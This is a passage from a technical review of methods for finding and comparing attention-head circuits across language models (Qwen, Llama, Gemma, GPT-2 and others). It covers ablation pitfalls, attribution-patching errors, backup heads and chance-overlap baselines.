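| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | L18.H15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | L15.H4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 42 | L25.H8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

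In Qwen2.5-3B, path patching revealed a route from L20.H12 to the two top heads, L24.H5 and L24.H7. The route then divides. L24.H5 mainly feeds a neuron in a later MLP block that favours "Yes", and L24.H7 feeds one that favours "No". A similar division appears in Qwen3-1.7B.

To see where the answer first appears, Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the residual stream along the two directions in which it varies most. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before the top head's layer and separate after it. In Llama they were already separate two layers before the top head, and in Gemma they began to separate seven layers before it. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads create the answer in Qwen, whereas in Llama and Gemma many heads contribute to it and the top head only amplifies an existing signal.

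The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its runner-up, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The PCA result is also less decisive than it looks, because the plot can miss information in directions that vary little. In Qwen2.5-3B, the route from L20.H12 means that some information about the order of the numbers exists before layer 24, though perhaps at other token positions.

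The results also vary within the Qwen family. The strongest connection between heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The evidence that Qwen models share the same connections therefore comes mostly from two models. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because they saw no clear set of heads to start from, so the study doesn't show that the connections in those models are different. The Llama and Gemma models are also the largest in the set and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned, which makes it harder to attribute their difference from Qwen to the developer.

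The depths of the top heads are more regular. In the four Qwen models, the top heads are 61% to 67% of the way through the network, and Gemma's is just below that range at 60%. A claim that top heads occur at the same depth, within a few percentage points, would therefore cover Gemma's weak top head but exclude Llama's much stronger one.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for heads that help to trigger refusals of harmful or politically sensitive requests. The best candidates were L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, L13.H7 in Phi-4-mini and L13.H2 in Gemma-2-2B. These models have 36, 32 and 26 layers, so the heads are 47%, 41% and 50% of the way through. Frank also screened nine more models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found localized candidates in all nine. However, Frank declined to claim that the heads correspond across models.

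That restraint is justified. Some head will come first in any ranking, so finding a top head in each of twelve models doesn't show that the twelve heads do the same job. Their similar depths add only a little evidence that they do. The same is true of the top heads for comparing numbers.

### One algorithm in three models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tested more directly whether heads in different models do the same jobs. It used the base models Qwen3-4B (Alibaba), SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) and Llama-3.2-3B (Meta). Each prompt listed sentences followed by invented labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks, and ended with an unlabelled sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model has to infer their meanings from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

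Gao and Gao describe the following algorithm, with approximate numbers of heads for Qwen:

1. About 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", at the label token that follows it. That token now holds both the class and the label.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads in later layers attend to the label tokens whose recorded class matches, and copy their labels.
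4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the label that appeared most recently, because the readers favour recent examples.

A gate also controls where the readers attend. If at least one label has occurred twice, a signal at the end of the prompt makes them attend to the examples. Otherwise they mostly attend to the first token, which serves as an "attention sink" that takes up attention not needed elsewhere.

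Gao and Gao showed that the label tokens hold two separate pieces of information by running pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and patching keys and values between them. In all three models, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt affected the answer through the label tokens' values, while replacing a sentence with one from the other class affected it through the keys.

### What the architecture forces and what training decides

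Gao and Gao separate the features that any transformer using this method must have from those that training can vary. A head's attention weights always add to 1, so a reader that finds no matching example has to attend to something else. A class stored at a label token can attract a reader's attention only through that token's key. If another model did the task without the required features, they would consider their account refuted. They expect models to differ in which heads do each job, how many there are, which layers they are in and how strong the gate is.

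The readers' attention illustrates the distinction. Suppose a prompt has N examples, of which n match the new sentence. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching examples is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

where L is the match score for a matching example, S is the score for the attention sink, and r accounts for the rest of the prompt. Scores are relative to a non-matching example, which has a score of 0. The formula follows from how softmax works, provided that all matching examples get the same score, so its form is forced. Training sets the values of L, S and r for each head.

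With constants fitted on twelve-example prompts, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants worked fairly well with one example per class, but in both models they failed on prompts with eighteen examples, because each head's total attention to matching examples hardly grew when there were more of them. Much of the agreement with the formula comes from the shared architecture, so it is weak evidence that training led two models to the same solution.

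The features left to training are more informative.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with readers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share of a change of class that 20 readers carry | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Heads that work out the new sentence's class | Two carry 40% of the effect | Spread over many | Spread over many |
| Later attention heads relay the readers' output | Yes | Yes | No |
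| Heads in the final circuit | 189 (16% of all heads) | 122 (21%) | 163 (24%) |

The readers matter in all three models, but they affect the answer through different routes. In Qwen and SmolLM3, some of the readers' output passes through attention heads in the last six layers. In Llama, holding the inputs of the late attention heads and MLP blocks fixed did not weaken the readers' effect, so the readers must act on the answer directly.

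The first part of the gate also differs between models. Sixteen heads that detect repeated labels contribute to the gate signal in all three models, but Gao and Gao could show the expected effect on the answer only in Qwen. The gate is much weaker in Llama. When every label in the prompt was different, Llama still answered with one of them 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

Gao and Gao count a step as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction in each model and a matched control does not. The size of the effect can differ between models, and it varies by up to a factor of three. This standard is reasonable for claiming that the models share an algorithm, but someone who wants to edit the readers in Llama would still need to measure their strength and trace their connections in that model.

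They also trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters to show that the gate depends on the training data. In six runs where the labels in the prompt always helped to predict the answer, the models learned the task without developing a gate. In another set of runs, half the prompts had no repeated labels and an unpredictable answer, so copying a label from them never helped. All four models that learned the task in these runs developed a gate. Transformers therefore don't always need a gate, and its presence in models from three developers may mean that ordinary text also favors limiting when labels are copied.

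### Heads that are easy to miss one at a time

Even if two models use the same algorithm, a search can find the heads that implement it in one model and miss them in the other. Gao and Gao measured a head's effect as the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They used natural logarithms, so a margin of 2 means the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

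In Llama, Gao and Gao separately ablated each of the 288 heads in the last twelve layers. No single ablation changed the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 of them changed it by 0.03 or less. They then ranked the heads by these small effects and ablated the top-ranked ones together on new prompts.

| Change in the margin after ablation | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest single brake | +0.13 | +0.12 |
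| 24 brakes together | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Strongest single reader | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 20 readers together | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |

Gao and Gao say that the brakes can be detected individually in Qwen but not in Llama. The contrast may be less sharp than that, because the strongest single brake is about equally weak in both models. In both, testing the heads as a group gives a much clearer result than testing them separately. The individual tests were still informative in Llama, since ranking the heads by their small individual effects was good enough to pick out a group with a strong combined effect.

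The groups are this large partly because each head can contribute only a limited amount to the answer. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). When Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 readers, the margin fell by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that loss, so the ablated heads must also have carried information that these three lacked.

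Bhardia and colleagues stopped tracing the circuit in Llama and Gemma because no small set of heads stood out. They could have better tested whether there was a circuit to trace by ablating their top 20 heads together and comparing the result with ablating 20 random heads from the same layers.

### Matching head numbers in the Qwen3 family

One of Gao and Gao's results is hard to reconcile with the rule that separately trained models have unrelated head numbers. They searched four sizes of the Qwen3 base model, each from scratch. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers of 16 heads. Their two strongest brakes are in the same positions, L22.H7 and L26.H7, and they share nine reader positions. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers of 32 heads, and they share the positions of their five strongest brakes and their five strongest readers (L24.H22, L24.H29, L24.H30, L28.H0 and L29.H11).

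This can't plausibly be a coincidence. Even if the top five readers had to be in the same layers in both models, the chance of all five head numbers matching would be less than one in a million.

Gao and Gao don't know whether the cause is the starting weights, the order of the training data or the task itself. The last two seem unlikely to be enough on their own, because neither distinguishes head 11 from head 12. The two heads must already have differed in a similar way in both models. Most likely, the starting weights were related, for instance because Alibaba generated them in a similar way or built one model from another. Comparing the weights of the matching heads might help settle this.

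If the result holds up, the source model's head indices are worth trying in a model of a different size from the same family, provided that the two have the same number of layers and heads. The test takes very little compute, and comparing against a random set of heads from the same layers shows whether a match is better than chance. The result gives no reason to expect Qwen's indices to work in Llama.

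Gao and Gao also tested the 189 heads from Qwen3-4B's base model in its instruction-tuned version, this time with meaningful words as labels. The heads alone kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples, while a random set of the same size kept none. This agrees with other results for models with shared weights and suggests that Gao and Gao's findings about base models are relevant to chat models too.

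### Whether the same kinds of head matter

Xu also tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on three tasks besides IOI, and again concluded that the type of head that matters depends on the model. Two of these tasks show this well. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years with a later year. In variable binding, the prompt states which city each of two people lives in, and the model completes a sentence about one of them.

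For each task, Xu chose five heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the relevant earlier word and compared them with heads that attend to the previous token. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating each group.

| Task and heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than: heads attending to the first year | −69 | −1 | −5 |
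| Greater-than: previous token heads | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Variable binding: heads attending to the right city | +37 | −27 | −9 |
| Variable binding: previous token heads | −6 | −32 | −38 |

The five greater-than heads are crucial in Pythia but hardly affect OLMo's accuracy. Ablating them in OLMo did reduce the gap between the logits of later and earlier years by about 2, but later years still had higher logits. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models.

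In Pythia, ablating the variable-binding heads improved accuracy from 49% to 86%. Xu traced this to heads that mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and only secondarily to the city. After excluding these heads, Xu found five others whose removal cut accuracy by 16 points. But the same exclusion would have removed the heads that matter in OLMo, so a rule for choosing heads that works in one model can miss the circuit in another.

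Xu emphasizes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share both the same main kind of head and the same size of effect. That is a very strict test. Previous token heads have the largest effect in five of the twelve, and on variable binding the effects in OLMo and OLMoE are quite close (−32 and −38 points).

### Where the studies really disagree

Most of the studies are compatible. Anand and colleagues found that removing the retrieval heads for a given task does more damage in some models than in others, but this is little evidence about whether those heads work in the same way. Gao and Gao also found that different heads fill the roles in different models, and they claim only that the roles recur. Pandey's result would hold even if each model detected false statements in its own way, as long as it also used that method when responding to a mistaken user.

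By contrast, Xu examines whether the same kinds of head matter in models from different developers, as do Gao and Gao. Their answers differ, partly because they use different standards. Xu compares which kind of head has the largest effect, whereas Gao and Gao check whether the effect goes in the same direction. By Gao and Gao's standard, the S-inhibition heads in Xu's IOI experiment match across all three models.

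Other differences remain under either standard. On IOI, ablating the previous token heads greatly reduced Pythia's accuracy but improved OLMo's and OLMoE's. Gao and Gao found a similar reversal in Llama, where the heads with the strongest induction pattern keep the readers' attention on the first token instead of helping them read the examples. Ablating these heads raised the margin by about 1. Both studies suggest that a head's attention pattern is an unreliable guide to its effect in a new model. They differ on whether the overall algorithm is still the same, and comparing them can't settle this because they studied different tasks in different models.

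The evidence is also mixed on whether Qwen models concentrate a task in fewer heads than Llama models do. Bhardia and colleagues found this for comparing numbers, though their own scores for Llama partly contradict it. Gao and Gao found it for one step of in-context learning, in which two heads in Qwen perform much of the computation that is spread over many heads in Llama. But the readers and brakes are large groups in both models. Concentration seems to depend on the step as well as the model, so it would be risky to assume that Qwen circuits are generally more concentrated than Llama circuits.

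None of these studies can separate the effect of the developer from that of the random seed, because each uses only one pretraining run of each model. Xu acknowledges this problem for the 1-billion-parameter models. Researchers would have to run the same search on several models of one architecture, pretrained from different seeds, and check whether models from different developers differ more than these do.

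## Searching the new model from scratch

To find out which components a target model uses, researchers have to search it from scratch. If they test only the source model's heads, they can't tell whether other heads matter more. For example, Llama-7B's 72 entity-tracking heads worked well enough in Goat-7B to be mistaken for the whole circuit, but a fresh search there found 175 heads.

Researchers should also run the same code on the source model, even if someone has already published its circuit. Otherwise, a difference between the two circuits could come from a difference in method. This also tests the code, since a search that misses well-established heads in the source model can't be trusted in the target model.

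### Fixing the protocol

Before running anything on the target model, the researchers should write down how they will search and what result would count as finding a circuit. They should also keep the source model's head indices out of the search until it is finished. Ablating almost any head has some effect, so someone who starts with L9.H9 will probably find that it does something and may stop looking. A protocol for IOI might look like this:

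| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | Logit of the correct name minus logit of the other name |
| Minimum performance | The correct name has the higher logit in at least 80% of sentences |
| Components | Every attention head and MLP block |
| Replacement output | The component's output on the corrupted sentence, with its average as a second check |
| Prompts | 100 pairs for choosing components and 100 new pairs for testing them |
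| Control | 200 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer |
| Success | Ablating the chosen heads does more damage than at least 95% of the random sets |

Keeping the chosen numbers fixed once the results are in matters more than their exact values. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, looked for the heads that GPT-2 small needs to copy a repeated sequence of words, and tested whether the top five mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. With 200 prompts per task, the p-value against random heads was 0.078, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But Huang had committed to a single larger run with 500 prompts, where the p-value rose to 0.274.

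When deciding how many heads to include in the circuit, it is better to fix a procedure than a number. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave the relevant token at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would, a threshold that came from Pythia-410M. Xu then tried other thresholds on three larger models, and the best one varied. It was at least 100 times in OLMo 1B, which left two heads, and about 30 times in Pythia 1B, which gave six heads instead of the three above the original threshold. The original threshold still captured at least 94% of the effect in each model, but these percentages are rough because the models got only 1% to 5% of the test sequences right to begin with. Even so, a rule such as "add heads in ranked order until ablating more of them makes no further difference" would adapt to each model.

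### Checking the behaviour and rebuilding the prompts

The target model may not show the behaviour at all, even if its overall performance looks similar. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave three small instruction-tuned models arithmetic problems with worked solutions and found that they often copied the last number instead of calculating the answer. When Liu added a sentence giving a wrong answer at the end, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B repeated the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma-2-2B did so only 12% to 19% of the time, on the problems it could answer without the added sentence. Yet Qwen and Gemma solved almost the same share of ordinary problems (67% and 66%), so someone who compared only their accuracy might search Gemma for a copying circuit it seldom uses.

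The score must also be able to change under ablation. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answers. The logit difference and the log-probability of the correct answer can detect such changes. Neither helps when the model can't do the task, because if ablating a head makes an already unlikely answer slightly less likely, that isn't evidence of a circuit for arithmetic. The model's failure at arithmetic also weakens Huang's comparison between copying and arithmetic.

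Next, the researchers have to rebuild the prompts for the target model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One common test changes a two-digit number that must be a single token. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, note that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers, so the test doesn't work there without changes. Names can also cause trouble. The corrupted IOI sentence replaces the second "John" with "Mary". If the tokenizer splits "Mary" into two tokens but keeps "John" as one, the corrupted sentence is one token longer, and patching by position copies each later word's activations onto its neighbour.

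The simplest solution is to use only names that are single tokens in both models. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that normally drops any pair whose two prompts differ in length. It dropped 69 of the 334 pairs in one of the paper's datasets. The library would drop different pairs with a different tokenizer, so researchers should use only the pairs it keeps for both models.

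Chat templates shift positions too. In GPT-2's tokenizer, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, numbered 0 to 13. Suppose a chat template adds five tokens before the sentence and four after it:

| Token | Position in plain text | Position in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | 9 | 14 |
| Final "to" | 13 | 18 |
| Last token before the model's answer | 13 | 22 |

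A script written for plain text that patches position 9 would now patch "went", and one that patches position 13 would patch the comma. A script that always patches the last token would patch the end of the template, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. That word may well not be a name.

To avoid this, researchers can identify positions by their content, such as "the second mention of John", and place the unfinished sentence at the start of the model's own reply. The model then predicts the next word from "to", as it does in plain text. Liu did something similar by putting the worked solution in the model's reply and letting the model add the answer. Given correct solutions, Qwen and Llama almost always answered correctly, but Gemma did only about 60% of the time in several experiments. Liu attributes this to how the inserted text interacts with Gemma's template, but also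 reports 99.7% for Gemma on what appears to be the same test. Gemma 2 also has no place for a system message (general instructions that come before the conversation), so Liu moved it into the user's message.

Even harmless-looking additions can affect models differently. A sentence without numbers, added after the solution, reduced Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 78% but hardly affected Llama's. For an instruct model, it is worth searching both in plain text, to compare it with the base model, and in the chat template, which is how people use it.

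### Scoring every head and MLP block

The search should cover every layer, because the circuit may be in different layers in the new model. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads and name movers are in layers 7 to 10, but searching only those layers in GPT-2 medium would miss name movers such as L16.H15. The search should also include the MLP blocks, even if the published circuit lists only heads.

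Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. Patching each one directly on 100 prompt pairs takes 105,600 runs, whereas attribution patching takes 200 forward and 100 backward runs. In a small model, the difference hardly matters. Huang's main experiment, which ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately, took 3 minutes and 19 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a graphics card.

Zhang and Wang tested the accuracy of the low-compute estimates by comparing them with direct patching results. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. A dash means there is no usable result.

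| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | – | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The errors don't clearly grow with model size, but they are much larger for factual recall than for IOI. This may be due to how Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts rather than to the tasks themselves. They swapped a name in the IOI prompts, but for the other two tasks they replaced a word with a random token, which probably changes the activations more. A linear estimate gets less accurate as the change gets bigger, so small and natural changes to the prompt are safer.

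Errors of this size can move a head on or off the list. In GPT-2 small, L4.H11 has the seventh-largest real effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because it underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. Wang and colleagues list it as a previous token head, though Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head. Attribution patching still found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects, which is good enough for a first pass. But its top 20 and the actual top 20 have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.90, even though both lists describe the same model.

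Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily make the estimates more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in one test on GPT-2. They also found that estimates for the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts, so the errors don't cancel out. They therefore patched a few prompts directly and used the errors they found to correct the other estimates. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. However, they project that the method may need up to a few thousand prompts before it saves computation overall, many more than most circuit searches use.

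Zhang and Wang propose a different correction that accounts for the curvature of the model's response, and it reduced the error on almost every task. They suggest correcting only the estimates flagged as unreliable, but this still requires computing the curvature term for every head, because flagging uses the same term. Their correction takes two backward runs per head and prompt, while patching the head directly takes one forward run and gives the exact answer, so direct patching is better for a short list of candidates.

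What a short list can't reveal is a component that attribution patching has wrongly scored near zero. *AtP* (2024) identifies two common causes:

- **Saturated attention.** If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query could still move the attention elsewhere.
- **Cancellation.** A component may help the answer through one route and hurt it through another. The two estimated effects can then cancel almost exactly, even if the real effects don't.

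It also describes a way to check for missed components by setting the high scorers aside and directly patching random groups of the rest. If these groups have little effect, the first pass probably hasn't missed much.

For a large model, it is sensible to score every component with attribution patching, patch the top 100 or so directly, and then patch random groups of the rest. If the circuit consists only of heads, patching every head may be feasible. Zhang and Wang apparently did this to measure the errors in the table, even for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 50 to 200 prompts per task.

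### Testing the candidates on new prompts

Some heads rank highly partly because they happened to do well on the prompts used to choose them, so their effects need to be measured on new prompts. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average. The average drop was 0.03 for random sets of five heads and 0.05 for sets drawn from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind matched the chosen heads.

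Matching the control heads to the circuit's heads by layer is important because some layers matter more than others for almost any task. This can be difficult in a model with few heads per layer. Gemma 2 2B has eight, so if the circuit includes five heads in one layer, only three are left for the control, and researchers also have to use heads from neighbouring layers.

Beating these controls doesn't prove that the heads form the circuit for the task. Huang's five heads were L0.H0, L0.H7, L0.H10, L1.H3 and L11.H0. None is on Wang and colleagues' list of induction heads, although the task is the kind of copying that induction heads do. Four of the five are in the first two layers and may be heads the model needs for almost everything. Huang therefore doesn't claim that they perform induction. To rule out such heads, researchers should measure the effect of the same ablations on a second task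 that the model can do, and patch from corrupted prompts that differ from the originals only in the relevant detail.

Huang's test also averaged the effects of ablating heads one at a time, which can miss heads that compensate for one another. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ablated the chosen heads together, compared the result with ablating random heads from the same layers, and then ablated all the heads in those layers to see how large the effect could be. Xu trained six 51-million-parameter models from different seeds to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one model, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while ablating four random heads from that layer did not lower it. All six models learned the task, but they used different heads.

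### Ablating at the wrong point

A search can also return the wrong heads because of a small mistake in the code. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, z₁ to z₁₂. The model puts them side by side to make a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, whose block W_O,h belongs to head h:

layer output = [z₁, z₂, …, z₁₂] W_O = z₁W_O,1 + z₂W_O,2 + … + z₁₂W_O,12

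Ablating one head requires setting its z to zero before this multiplication. The layer output also has 768 numbers, so it is easy to set 64 of those to zero by mistake, and the code will still run without an error. Each of those numbers contains contributions from all 12 heads, so this removes a little of every head's output.

Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared the two versions on the copying task. The effects that the two versions assigned to the heads were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their top-five lists shared no heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

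If researchers searched the source model correctly but made this mistake in the target model, they would probably conclude that the circuit had moved, even if the two models were identical. If they made it in both models, they could find a false match between sibling models with shared weights. Fine-tuning usually barely changes the directions in the residual stream, so zeroing the same 64 numbers would probably do similar damage in both models, and the two wrong lists would look alike.

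Huang's code includes tests that catch the mistake. They check that the ablation changes only the chosen head's part of the input to W_O, and that the model's original output returns once the ablation is switched off. The input to W_O is also the right place to ablate a single head in models with grouped-query attention.

### Zero and mean ablation can name different heads

A head may produce almost the same output on every prompt. Suppose that, along some direction, it outputs 10.2 on one prompt and 9.8 on another. Setting the output to zero removes about 10 units that later layers depend on, which can badly hurt the model's performance. Replacing it with the average of 10 changes it by only 0.2. The large effect of zeroing would then show that the model needs the constant part of the output, even though the head contributes almost nothing to the choice between answers.

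Liu's arithmetic study may include such a case. Liu ranked the heads by how much they attended to the correct answer in the worked solution, then set the outputs of the top five to zero. The table shows the effect on accuracy in percentage points.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without ablation | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Top five heads | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| Five other heads | 0 | +1 | 0 |
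| Most harmful single head | 0 | −19 (L14.H4) | 0 |

In Gemma, zeroing L14.H4 did more damage than zeroing the top five heads together, but when Liu replaced its output with its average, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. A search using zero ablation would therefore rank this head first, while one using mean ablation would leave it out. A search based on attention alone would also miss it, because it isn't among the five heads that attend most to the answer.

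Liu says that zero ablation and mean ablation agree better for larger groups of heads. Replacing 20 heads with their averages reduced accuracy by 52 points in Gemma and 33.5 in Qwen, so both models clearly rely on these groups. The agreement is weaker in Llama, where mean ablation never reduced accuracy by more than 6.5 points, although zeroing just five heads had reduced it by 20.

To find the heads that carry the relevant information, the best replacement for a head's output is usually its output on a matching corrupted prompt. This keeps the output realistic and changes mainly the detail under study. The head's average output is a good second check, and researchers should calculate it separately for each model from that model's own prompts. Setting the output to zero is less useful and can inflate the overlap between two models, because heads that almost every task needs may rank highest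 in both. Researchers have to use the same replacement in both models.

### Backup heads and widely spread effects

Another problem is that backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways GPT-2 small compensates when the name movers are ablated. The backup heads attend more to the correct name, which raises its logit, and the negative name movers attend less to it, so they lower its logit less than before.

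Models other than GPT-2 small also do this. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later layers compensate for ablated heads in several models on ordinary text. The compensation was imperfect and varied between heads, so multiplying every measured effect by the same factor won't correct for it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the word "repair", arguing that on IOI much of the effect comes from heads that already oppose the name movers in the intact model and do so less when the name movers' output is removed. On either account, ablating a head makes it look less important than it is.

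A search also tends to miss the backup heads, since ablating them does little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one separately. The chance that a known backup head ranked above an ordinary head was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. It then removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects had grown, which raised that chance to 0.94.

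This suggests that any fresh search should include a second round. After finding the main heads, researchers can ablate them all and score the rest again. They can also patch clean outputs into the corrupted run, which can reveal heads that are sufficient but not necessary. Without this round, a small shift of work from a name mover to its backup could look like one head leaving the circuit and another joining it, even though both do the same job as before.

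In other cases, the effect is spread so widely that no small group of heads stands out. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing Liu's top five heads had no effect on 100 test problems. When Liu zeroed more heads on a set of 200 problems, accuracy fell from 99.5% with all heads intact to 89.5% with 12 zeroed, 67.5% with 15 and 22% with 20. A researcher who stopped at five heads would have concluded that Qwen has no circuit for this behaviour, or at least none like Llama's.

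A model can rely on a group of heads even if no single head has a measurable effect, so researchers should ablate progressively larger groups, such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads, and compare each with random groups from the same layers. If accuracy falls much faster for the top heads than for the random ones, the model relies on the top heads. But if a circuit contains dozens of weak heads, small errors will change which ones are selected, so researchers should be less confident about exactly which heads belong to it.

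### What CircuitKIT automates

CircuitKIT carries out many of these steps. It builds prompt pairs from a table of data, matches their lengths and detects the model's chat template. Before the search, it can check whether the model answers correctly often enough, whether the answers are single tokens, and whether the prompts produce a clear logit difference. Afterwards, it measures the circuit's faithfulness and compares the circuit with random ones of the same size.

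It offers 13 search methods. Seth and colleagues say they have tested six of them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. They compared the six on IOI in GPT-2 small by counting how many of 15 heads from the known circuit appeared among each method's top 15 components.

| Method | How it chooses components | Patching score | Ablation score | Known heads found | Time in seconds |
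|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient at one point | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | Average gradient along a straight path | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | Average gradient along an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | Removes connections that make little difference | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | Trains a mask over the components | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | Traces the relevant part of each activation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

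Both scores measure faithfulness. The patching score replaces the outputs of components outside the circuit with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, while the ablation score sets those outputs to zero. CD-T scored well on both without finding any of the 15 heads, because 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. Someone who searched the source model with EAP-IG and the target model with CD-T could easily conclude that the circuit had not transferred, even if the two models were the same. ACDC did poorly partly because the test forced its circuit to a fixed size.

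The main comparison across model families covers only EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues ran the method on IOI and the greater-than task in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models, changing only the model's name. The patching scores were all at least 0.91, but the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The circuits are also large. The one for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of the model's 528 components (70%), so a high patching score is less impressive than it would be for a small circuit. On IOI, the circuit for Gemma-2-2B did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size.

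The results show that EAP-IG runs on all these models, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the right heads in each one. To check the heads, researchers still need to patch the leading candidates directly and add their own layer-matched control, since CircuitKIT's random circuits match only the circuit's size.

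## Comparing the two circuits

The number of heads that the same search finds in both models means little without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the number that two unrelated lists of heads would share by chance, and the ceiling is the number that two searches of the same model would share.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

In a hypothetical example, a base model and a heavily fine-tuned descendant each have 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). Running circuit discovery from scratch on each model finds 20 heads per model, six of which are on both lists. The two lists contain 34 different heads, so their Jaccard overlap is 6/34, or 0.18.

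That sounds low, but two random lists would share far fewer. Each of the 20 heads on the second list would have a 20 in 1,024 chance of being on the first, so the expected number of shared heads is 20 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.4. The probability of exactly k shared heads follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(1004, 20 − k) / C(1024, 20)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator is the number of lists that contain k of the first circuit's 20 heads and 20 − k of the other 1,004, and the denominator is the number of all possible lists of 20 heads. Adding up the probabilities for six or more shared heads gives about 0.0000008, or less than one in a million.

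This baseline is too easy to beat, because circuits are rarely scattered over the whole model. If both circuits lie in the same eight layers, which have 256 heads in total, two random lists would share about 1.6 heads on average. This figure still assumes that the heads are spread evenly over the eight layers. A stricter baseline keeps the number of heads that each circuit has in each layer. If the circuits have a and b heads in a layer of 32, they would share a × b / 32 heads there on average by chance, and the total is the sum over all layers. For the last row of the table, suppose that each circuit has ten heads in layer 17 and one head in each of the same ten other layers.

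| Random lists drawn from | Expected shared heads | Expected Jaccard overlap | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
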